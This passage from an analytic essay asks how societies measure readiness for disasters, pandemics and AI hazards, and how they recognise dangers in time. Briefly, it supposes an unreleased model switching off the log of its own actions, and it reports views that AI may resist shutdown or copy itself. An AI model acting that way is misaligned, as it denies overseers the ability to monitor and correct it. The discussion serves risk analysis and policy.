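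The way disasters are selected for the data could also hide a real effect of either. Toya and Skidmore took their disasters from EM-DAT, a database maintained by researchers in Belgium and used in most work in this field. An event generally enters it if at least 10 people die, at least 100 people are affected, the government declares an emergency or it asks for international help. A country that protects its people well may keep a dangerous storm from meeting any of these criteria, and the data would then leave out a case where its protection worked.

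Suppose that the same ten storms strike two imaginary countries, A and B, and that A is better prepared. The eight weaker storms do so little harm in A that they never enter the database.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in each of the two strongest storms | 30 | 60 |
| Deaths in each of the eight weaker storms | 0 | 15 |
| Storms in the database | 2 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 60 | 240 |
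| Deaths per recorded storm | 30 | 24 |

A has a quarter of B's deaths, but more deaths per recorded storm. A researcher who studied only recorded storms would conclude that good preparation made storms slightly deadlier. This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts the result. Yearly death totals like Kahn's are less affected, because the unrecorded storms would have added few deaths.

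Mercer and Reed tried to reduce the problem by treating the exact toll as unknown in any disaster with five or fewer deaths. They call this method ad hoc, and it can't add storms that are missing from the database.

Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, deals with the problem by separately studying the chance that an extreme event does any damage and the amount of damage when it does. He measures state capacity partly by how governments raise money. Countries with a larger public sector were better at preventing extreme events from doing harm. Countries that raised more of their revenue through income taxes, which require a state to know what people earn and get them to pay, were better at reducing harm once it occurred. Preventing harm mattered more than reducing it. If Tol is right, studies of recorded disasters miss the larger part of what capable governments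 achieve. This might also explain why Mercer and Reed found no benefit from a larger government.

### Disasters that weaken institutions

Disasters may also make institutions worse. Rahman and co-authors found that storms lowered democracy scores in island states. If disasters damage institutions, countries with many deaths will tend to have poor institutions even where those institutions did not contribute to the deaths.

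Disasters can also keep countries poor. In his review of earlier research, Tol describes substantial evidence that they slow economic growth, most of all in poorer countries, where few people have insurance or savings to rebuild with. Poverty then leaves those countries more exposed to the next disaster. Some of the link between poverty and deaths therefore reflects harm from earlier disasters.

Cevik and Jalles tried to guard against reverse causation by comparing each year's deaths with the previous year's corruption, which the later disasters could not have affected. But a country that often has disasters will have had earlier ones, and those may have shaped its institutions.

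Disasters can improve institutions. Ahlbom and Povitkina report that the Turkish press attacked the government's incompetent emergency planning after a series of disasters in the 1990s, and that the response to the 2003 Bingöl earthquake was more efficient. Tol thinks a disaster is as likely to entrench corruption as to topple a corrupt government. Where disasters lead to reform, places with frequent disasters tend to have better institutions, so simple comparisons would understate how many lives those institutions save.

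### From building codes to relief

The size of the effect is statistically uncertain, but particular disasters show how institutions can save lives or fail to. Some of the most important decisions are made long before the disaster. A building code protects people only if somebody enforces it during construction, and politicians who expect to leave office before the next earthquake have little reason to pay for inspections. In Sichuan, thousands of children died in badly built schools. Haiti had no sound building code and no proper inspections. A country that becomes honest and rich still has its old buildings. Japan has little corruption and high incomes, but many people died in Kobe when houses built before the country adopted its earthquake code collapsed.

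Poor maintenance can also make a disaster deadlier. More than 10,000 people died when Storm Daniel struck Libya in 2023. The rain was extreme, but Vesco and colleagues report that experts mainly blame years of civil war and weak government, during which the dams above the city of Derna fell into disrepair.

Warning and evacuation save people whom buildings and dams can't protect, but neither works without the other. A forecast is little use to a family that has no road to a shelter or no reason to trust the official telling them to leave. Bangladesh spent decades improving its warning systems and local preparation. Before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, millions of people moved to safety, and far fewer died than in comparable floods of earlier decades.

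When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, the government obstructed international aid and excluded poor communities and ethnic minorities from relief. Vesco and colleagues believe it neglected the minorities in the flooded Irrawaddy delta to weaken its political opponents. A government can therefore have the means to help and choose not to use them, which is one reason accountability might matter as well as competence.

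A country can score high on institutional quality and still fail at some of these steps. The United States scores well, but when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, levels of government failed to communicate with each other and local preparation was lacking. A country with a low score can also respond well. Ahlbom and Povitkina use Bangladesh to illustrate a score of only 3 out of 10, while Vesco and colleagues credit its success to capable and accountable institutions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the score covers corruption, law and order and the bureaucracy across the whole country, while evacuating a coast requires a few organisations that do one job well. Bangladesh built that ability through decades of repeated cyclones, and a country facing a new danger from AI may not get such practice.

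## What COVID-19 showed about measuring preparedness in advance

Studies of natural disasters measure, after the event, how well countries protected people, but a government facing a new danger needs to know beforehand where its response would fail. Many organisations publish indices that score countries on some ability. *Should policy makers trust composite indices* points out that most of these indices are never tested against real events. The Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their readiness for epidemics, was tested by COVID-19 within months of its publication.

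The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), 110 researchers spent a year collecting and checking answers to 140 questions about 195 countries, using only public information. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government. Experts weighted these categories for the overall score. *Global health security and universal health coverage* reports that detection and rapid response counted most, at 19.2% each, and the risk environment least, at 12.8%.

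The United States came first in the Global Health Security Index with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The average score was 40.2, and NTI's main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared.

### Scores and deaths

In the first comparisons, the index predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' scores with their deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. The result was similar (0.37) for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of preparedness run by the World Health Organization (WHO). *Evaluation of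 joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports that other teams also found the index a poor guide, both across 195 countries and among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

But reported deaths are a poor basis for such comparisons. A country with few laboratories fails to count many of its COVID-19 deaths, so it looks safer than it was. Countries with high scores also tend to have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19, and the epidemic generally reached these countries earlier. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the relationship between scores and deaths in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and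 by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55).

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for undercounting and age in 183 countries. Instead of reported deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age:

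ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σᵢ (US COVID-19 death rate at age i × number of people of age i)

Suppose the American rate were 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 people over 65. Two imaginary countries each have 10 million people and 30,000 excess deaths. In one, 5% of people are over 65, so American rates would give 17,000 deaths, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.76. In the other, 20% are over 65, so American rates would give 38,000 deaths, and the ratio is 0.79. The two countries have the same crude death rate, but the younger one did much worse for its age structure.

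Before the age adjustment, the index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths per head (0.11). After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. Among countries with the same income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 reduction in the ratio. For a country at the world average ratio of 1.79, a score 20 points higher would correspond to a ratio of about 0.95, or roughly half the deaths. The main calculation used the 2021 edition of the index, which was published during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

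*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* makes the corrections one at a time. The table gives its results, adjusted for income, for deaths in the 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Death figures used | Deaths for each extra 10% on the index | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% more | 7% fewer to 14% more |
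| Corrected for missing data | 7% fewer | 17% fewer to 4% more |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 10% fewer | 19% fewer to no change |

However, Madden (2026) found in *Covid-19 related excess mortality* that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of a selection of countries. The reversal in the worldwide studies is therefore probably due in large part to poor countries with young populations, which also have the least reliable death records.

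The result depends on who estimates the missing deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the index and deaths disappeared. In countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, and all three groups have to use statistical models there. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths as the official count. The study is a good reason to distrust low estimates, but it doesn't show that IHME's are right. Three of the paper's eight authors also worked at NTI, which helped create the index, though the paper did include the results that went against it.

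Risk environment was the only category in which better scores were associated with fewer deaths in all three sets of estimates. The experts had given this category the least weight, and much of it concerns the general quality of government and infrastructure rather than epidemics. This fits evidence from natural disasters, where effective government was also associated with fewer deaths.

The PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality, except in island jurisdictions, where there was no meaningful relationship between the two. Some islands protected themselves by keeping the virus out, an ability the index did not measure well.

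### Trust in government and in other people

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021. They separated the number of infections from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died, because the things that prevent infection may differ from those that save people who are already ill. They first adjusted for background conditions. Age accounted for 47% of the variation between countries in the fatality ratio. For infections, the largest contribution from any background condition was about 5%, from the share of people living less than 100 metres above sea level.

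They then tested measures of preparedness, healthcare and politics one at a time. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the WHO's reviews had a meaningful link with infections or the fatality ratio. Government effectiveness had no significant link with them either. But in the study by Ledesma and colleagues, which also used IHME's estimates, it had one of the strongest links with deaths. The two teams adjusted for different factors, and a modest link with total deaths may be too weak to detect when infections and the fatality ratio are analysed separately.

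Trust had a clearer link with infections. Interpersonal trust, measured as the share of survey respondents who said most people can be trusted, accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government accounted for 7.4%. Less corruption also went with fewer infections. None of these measures had a significant link with the fatality ratio. This is plausible, because trust may affect whether people follow distancing advice but can do less for a patient already in hospital.

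Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many fewer infections there would have been worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust and the links between trust and infections were causal. Infections would have been about 13% lower with Denmark's trust in government (margin of error 6% to 18%) and about 40% lower with its interpersonal trust (24% to 51%).

The links may not be causal. Countries with little interpersonal trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and the researchers tested each measure separately, so another factor may explain the link with trust. Some of the surveys date from as late as 2021, by which time a government that handled the pandemic well may have gained trust by doing so. The infection figures are also estimates, which IHME modelled from deaths, hospital records and reported cases.

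It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. But trust was already linked to fewer infections in the first ten months of the pandemic, before vaccines were widely available. Smartphone data showed that people reduced their movement more in countries with less corruption, but the study reports no such link for trust. People in trusting societies may have worn masks or isolated more reliably, but this study can't establish that. Bollyky and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and say that finding causes would take more data and a different kind of study.

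### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

The United States had strong laboratories, disease surveillance and a large epidemiology workforce, but 40 of 57 high-income countries had a lower age-adjusted death ratio than it did. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this to different strategies in different states, rules that delayed the use of testing equipment, and mixed messages to the public. New Zealand, which had one of the lowest ratios, coordinated its institutions, approved tools quickly and won broad support for its measures.

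NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* concedes that capacity is not enough if a country fails to use it. It also points to warnings in the individual American scores, which the overall score does not show. The country ranked 175th of 195 on access to healthcare, and it scored zero for public confidence in government because less than 25% of the public had confidence in it.

An average hides such weaknesses because a high score in one area offsets a low one in another. In a real response, one missing step can make the others ineffective. Suppose a response has four steps, all of which must succeed, and an index gives each step's chance of success as a score out of 100.

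| | Detection | Decision | Supplies | Public cooperation | Average score | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 15 | 75 | 13% |
| Country B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 18% |

A ranks above B but is less likely to succeed, assuming the steps are independent. No real index measures chances of success this exactly.

The index also relied on public documents, which are better evidence that a plan exists than that it works. Fewer than 5% of countries required tests of their emergency operations centres at least once a year. A realistic exercise might have revealed some problems before the pandemic, such as a laboratory that lacked permission to run a test. It would have been less useful for predicting whether a political leader would take scientific advice or people would still follow the rules after a year.

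Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans rather than a forecast, and an inventory can still help a government find gaps. Bollyky and colleagues add that some of the abilities it measures, such as laboratory capacity, may matter more against a different disease. But a high rank is not evidence that a country will respond well.

### Indices of readiness for AI

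The best-known AI indices mainly measure whether countries are ready to adopt the technology. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has largely measured how ready governments are to use AI in public services. What these indices measure may also help a country respond to a danger, since skilled officials can repair systems as well as buy them, and some of the rules they count may prevent harm. But a country could rank high and still have no plan for a large AI-enabled attack.

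Adoption can also make a country easier to harm. Widespread internet access counts as a strength in an index of readiness to adopt AI. But the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues treats it as a sign of vulnerability to cyberattacks, because people who depend on digital services lose more when those services fail.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for two types of risk: cyberattacks, and chemical or biological attacks. They used separate indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity for each type. The table gives some of their findings.

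| | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Infant mortality, a rough guide to the population's health, was 3.2 per 1,000 births, against an OECD average of 4.0 | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees reported cyberattacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Full marks in the Global Health Security Index for real-time disease surveillance | Only two of six hospitals surveyed in Queensland had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year |
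| Adaptive capacity | A place in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

The bottom row again contrasts capacity on paper with capacity in use. A country can have excellent cybersecurity policies that most of its government bodies fail to meet.

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the findings into an overall score, which keeps weaknesses visible. But they had no baseline, because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries. Nobody knows what level of compliance would keep an AI-enabled attack from causing serious damage, so the 15% figure looks bad but is hard to interpret. Many of their sources were themselves rankings, and a country can rank near the top even when every country is poorly prepared. They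 also took much of their biological data from the Global Health Security Index, so the doubts about that index apply to their framework too. Their firmest conclusions are that Australia may have room to improve in areas such as medical stockpiles, checks on orders for dangerous materials, and the cybersecurity workforce.

The framework leaves out loss of control over AI, the danger that most concerns Carlsmith and Yudkowsky, because researchers have yet to define what would make a society able to deal with it.

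For cyberattacks, a baseline could come from past events. For example, researchers could count how many exposed services each country had repaired a week after the PHP flaws of October 2026. Such a count would measure what people actually did, though only for one kind of problem. Gandhi and colleagues list patching speed as one possible indicator.

### From disasters and pandemics to AI

Earthquakes, storms and epidemics recur, so societies can practise responding to them and researchers can check whether a measure of preparedness works. AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks also recur, as do accidents in which an AI system gives bad advice or disrupts a service. Researchers could compare countries' records on these as they do for floods. An AI-assisted biological attack would probably be much rarer. A permanent loss of control could happen only once, so researchers could not use earlier cases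 to validate a score for readiness to prevent it. They could use smaller failures instead only if Yudkowsky's critics are right about how much people can learn from weak systems.

Storms and viruses do not plan ways around a society's defences, although a virus evolves and its new variants may escape people's immunity. AI accidents are similar, but the systems involved may change quickly. People who misuse AI can study a defence and look for a way around it, and a misaligned system with enough ability might do the same. A preparedness score for these two hazards can go out of date as soon as attackers find a new method. Publishing detailed scores may also help attackers choose a target, so a government may have reason to keep some results private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

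Natural disasters also differ from AI hazards in that no company produces them for profit, though builders and officials can make an earthquake deadlier. Frontier AI comes from some of the richest companies in the countries that build it, and those governments may hesitate to restrict firms that bring them income and military advantage. This applies most directly to misalignment and to accidents caused by a developer's own systems. It applies less to a criminal who uses a freely available model, since the developer may no longer be able to stop him. It also applies differently to a country like Australia, which builds no frontier models and largely imports the hazard. However, an AI hazard may be preventable at its source, unlike an earthquake. An index for the United States or China should therefore measure whether the government can restrain its own developers.

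After most natural disasters, people outside the affected area can send doctors, food and money. Pandemics strain this help because many countries need the same supplies at once. Rich countries competed for COVID-19 vaccines, though some European countries also took in patients from their neighbours' overwhelmed hospitals. Plenty of outside help would be available after an AI-enabled attack on one hospital or small country, but much less might be available if the attack exploited a flaw in software that everyone uses, because the experts who might help would be busy repairing their own systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage that disrupted banks, airlines and police in Australia. AI did not cause the outage, but an AI accident or attack could spread through the same shared software. No outside help would be available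 if people everywhere permanently lost control of AI.

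## How a society recognises a danger and comes to agree on it

Before a society can respond to a danger, someone has to notice a sign of it and report it, experts have to judge what the sign means, and officials and the public have to accept that judgment.

In 1976 a warning went through all of these steps in the United States within a few months. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill that January with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Government advisers recommended mass vaccination, and President Ford agreed. Forty million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came.

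Hansen and Tickner's account is a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series of case studies from the European Environment Agency. In most of the other cases, by contrast, people warned early of a real hazard and nobody took preventive action.

### Getting evidence out of a company

Any doctor who tests patients can detect a new strain of flu, but the first signs of danger from an AI system may appear inside the company building it, where outsiders can't see them. Suppose an engineer notices that an unreleased model has switched off the log that records its actions. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a delayed release could lower the value of her shares. Her manager may also tell her it is only a bug, and she can't be sure he is wrong.

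Whistleblower protection makes it safer for an employee to report a danger to someone outside the company, for example by forbidding the company to dismiss her for it. Laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking would not help her if she reports a dangerous model that breaks no law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, goes further by protecting employees who work on safety at large AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger.

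Protecting staff who report dangers also changes what outsiders can conclude when nobody reports anything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's new model has a serious danger that its staff know about, and that staff never report a danger that isn't there. If they would report a real one only 5% of the time, silence lowers an outsider's estimate of that chance from 10% to 9.5%. If protection raises the reporting rate to 80%, silence lowers the estimate to 2.2%. In practice, some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so whoever receives them needs the skill to check them.

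Whistleblowers usually act against their employer's wishes. With incident reporting, organisations themselves routinely report events that did harm, or nearly did, to a regulator or a shared database. Together, these reports can reveal a pattern that no single organisation would notice, such as the same odd failure in ten hospitals. The Californian law also requires incident reporting for the most serious safety incidents.

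Reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall, if organisations report a larger share of them. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and organisations report 20% of them, then 60 happen the next year and organisations report half. Reports rise from 20 to 30, an increase of 50%, even though incidents fell by 40%. A regulator therefore needs an independent estimate of how many incidents go unreported, for example from inspecting a random sample of companies.

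### Why a hundred experts may count as two

Experts then have to judge what the evidence means. It is tempting to count how many of them are worried, but experts who attended the same courses and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r, their average opinion is as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

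The formula compares how much the average would vary by chance in the two cases, and it assumes that all the experts are equally reliable. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. Another 900 experts of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is two here. Variety helps more than extra numbers do. If the 100 experts came from two schools of 50, and the errors of one school were unrelated to those of the other, they would count as about four independent experts.

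AI experts seem to fall into schools. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of beliefs. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to become agents that try to preserve themselves. The table gives average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

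| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

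The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. According to the survey's table, 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the table. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry could have come before the knowledge.

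The sample was also small and probably unrepresentative. Only 10% of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

Disagreement about AI risk can persist through long discussion, which suggests that ignorance is not its main cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median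 sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both also thought AI was about 90% likely to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their disagreement about AI risk was therefore partly about civilizational competence.

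The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. One commenter on the study thought an argument that fails to persuade such good forecasters is probably weak. The suspicion is reasonable, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that people could settle within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

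Scholars in other fields are also slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Officials who wait for AI experts to agree may therefore wait a very long time.

### How likely a danger has to be

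Officials can act without agreement if they compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed danger. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is therefore better when

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If missing the danger would cost 99 times as much as a false alarm, officials should act whenever the probability is above 1%.

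The rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If a measure prevents only a share e of the harm, e × C_M replaces C_M, so a measure that prevents none of it is never justified, however large the danger. In the example, a measure that prevents half the harm is justified only if the danger's probability is above about 2%, and one that prevents a tenth only if it is above about 9%.

The 1976 vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. On these figures alone, the programme was worth starting if a similar pandemic was more than about 3.3% likely and the vaccine would have prevented all of the loss. If it would have prevented half, the threshold was about 6.5%. The true threshold was higher, because the programme also led to some deaths. But Hansen and Tickner are right that the decision was not obviously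 wrong, given what scientists believed at the time.

Officials could also have produced the vaccine and stored it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, as one adviser suggested. The committee never properly discussed this in its meeting. According to some experts, a few members considered it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. They may have been right, but the rule applies to each measure separately, so a cheap precaution can be worth taking at a probability too low to justify an expensive one.

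This also makes the disagreement about AI matter less. If a measure is justified only when the risk is above 1%, the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study should support it and the sceptics should oppose it. But even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should support a fully effective measure if a catastrophe would do more than about 830 times as much harm as a false alarm. Testing models for dangerous abilities might well meet that condition, though testing alone doesn't prevent a catastrophe. A worldwide ban on AI research would meet it much less easily.

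The rule needs a probability, and for AI nobody can calculate one from past cases. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, which a single number conceals. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face and three hidden faces that may also have stars. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. Officials can act without knowing more if the whole of such a range is above the threshold. If the threshold falls inside the range, gathering more information may be more useful than arguing about the best single estimate.

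### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution fear that a low threshold leads to a flood of needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples and found 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment. They accepted only four:

- the vaccination campaign of 1976;
- the warning labels that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, because it caused cancer in rats;
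- American officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation;
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned as badly as the year before.

About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain. The evidence was still uncertain for another third, and most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation or cases where critics had looked at only one part of the risk. An earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, gives the same four cases, but it comes from the same research, so it is not an independent check on the count.

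Hansen and Tickner's review shows that critics' lists of false alarms were unreliable, but its count of 4 in 88, or about 5%, is not an estimate of how many precautionary measures are mistaken. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and took most of their cases from four works, rather than sampling all regulations. A needless rule that no critic had complained about could not appear in the review.

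The definition of a false alarm was also strict. Regulators had to have acted, and scientists had to be at least 67% confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Proving that something is harmless is hard, so a false alarm can stay in the uncertain group for decades. Without the uncertain cases, there were four false alarms and about 29 real risks, so about one in eight alarms was false.

The definition also excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Vaccination rates in Britain still fell. Excluding the claim makes sense in a study of regulation, but a society that wants to recognise dangers correctly should count such a scare as a failure.

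Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. However, they suggest that there were few false alarms partly because regulators tried so hard to avoid them. If so, more precaution would produce more false alarms. A government that acts on warnings with exactly a 1% chance of being right should expect 99 false alarms for every real danger. When a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, a record with almost no false alarms may mean that officials wait too long.

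### Waiting for a fire alarm

People may also stay quiet because they are afraid of looking foolish. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student in a group had independently been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups.

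According to Yudkowsky, each student saw that the others looked calm and didn't want to seem frightened. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that nothing short of AGI itself will serve as a fire alarm for AI. Any earlier sign will be open to dispute, because researchers can always say that the latest task AI has mastered was easier than people had thought.

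Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will see AGI coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. A survey of AI researchers gave a median of 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 121 years when the question was about every occupation. Yudkowsky concludes that the researchers had no real model of progress. Commenters pointed out that the researchers asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may explain part of the gap.

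In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that the signs of approaching AGI would stay open to dispute, and he has been largely right. He expected sceptics to still be saying that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots can now hold one, but people still disagree about what that means. In Field's 2025 survey, 42% of experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

His claim that people would remain afraid to speak has held up less well. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Officials have reacted in public to dangers from AI too, as when South Korea's held an emergency meeting about the Java flaw. But that flaw was a familiar kind of danger with a known remedy, and officials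 may be slower to speak about losing control of AI.

Ridicule also persists. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing such concerns as "fearmongering narratives" even though scientists as eminent as Stuart Russell held them. It argues that a warning of catastrophe deserves a serious hearing even if it is probably wrong. This follows from the threshold rule, since an investigation uses very few resources compared with what a catastrophe would destroy.

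Societies could also agree on an alarm in advance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute study said they would change their forecasts if an independent group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute estimated that answering one of its best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average. Governments might do better to agree on how they will respond to a given test result, which doesn't require everyone to agree on the probability of catastrophe.

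### Epistemic security

A sound warning achieves little if people can't tell it from a false one. Seger and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a society could be epistemically secure and still make an honest mistake, as the United States did about influenza in 1976.

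Seger and colleagues describe four threats. Adversaries and careless people can spread false information more easily than before. Important messages have to compete for attention with a great deal of other information. Closed communities reject whatever contradicts their views. Technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. AI may worsen all four, for example by producing persuasive falsehoods cheaply.

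These threats can reinforce one another. If a government tries to remove false claims about an AI accident, a community that already distrusts it may take the removal as proof of a cover-up. Seger and colleagues therefore warn against addressing each threat separately. They recommend mapping how information moves through a society, having a team look for weaknesses as an adversary would, and building relationships with expert advisers before a crisis. They developed these ideas in workshops on imaginary crises. Such workshops can reveal weaknesses but can't show that the remedies work.

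Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), adds that societies need more epistemic security as the risks they face grow. A society whose newspapers, universities and public debate stay as good as they are today could still become less able to cope with those risks.

Some of the confusion is deliberate. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited respected scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Their caution is useful in research, where a false claim can mislead others for years, but an official who adopts the same standard will act late on almost every new danger.

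Officials may have reasons not to recognise a danger. Once an agency acknowledges one, the public expects it to act and may ask why it didn't do so sooner, while the affected industry may accuse it of creating hysteria. Better information does not remove these pressures. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a conclusion from the agency's first set of case studies, published in 2001, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

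## Acting in time: the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Officials who accept that a technology is dangerous still have to control it while they can. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, gives the best-known account of why this is difficult.

### The Collingridge dilemma

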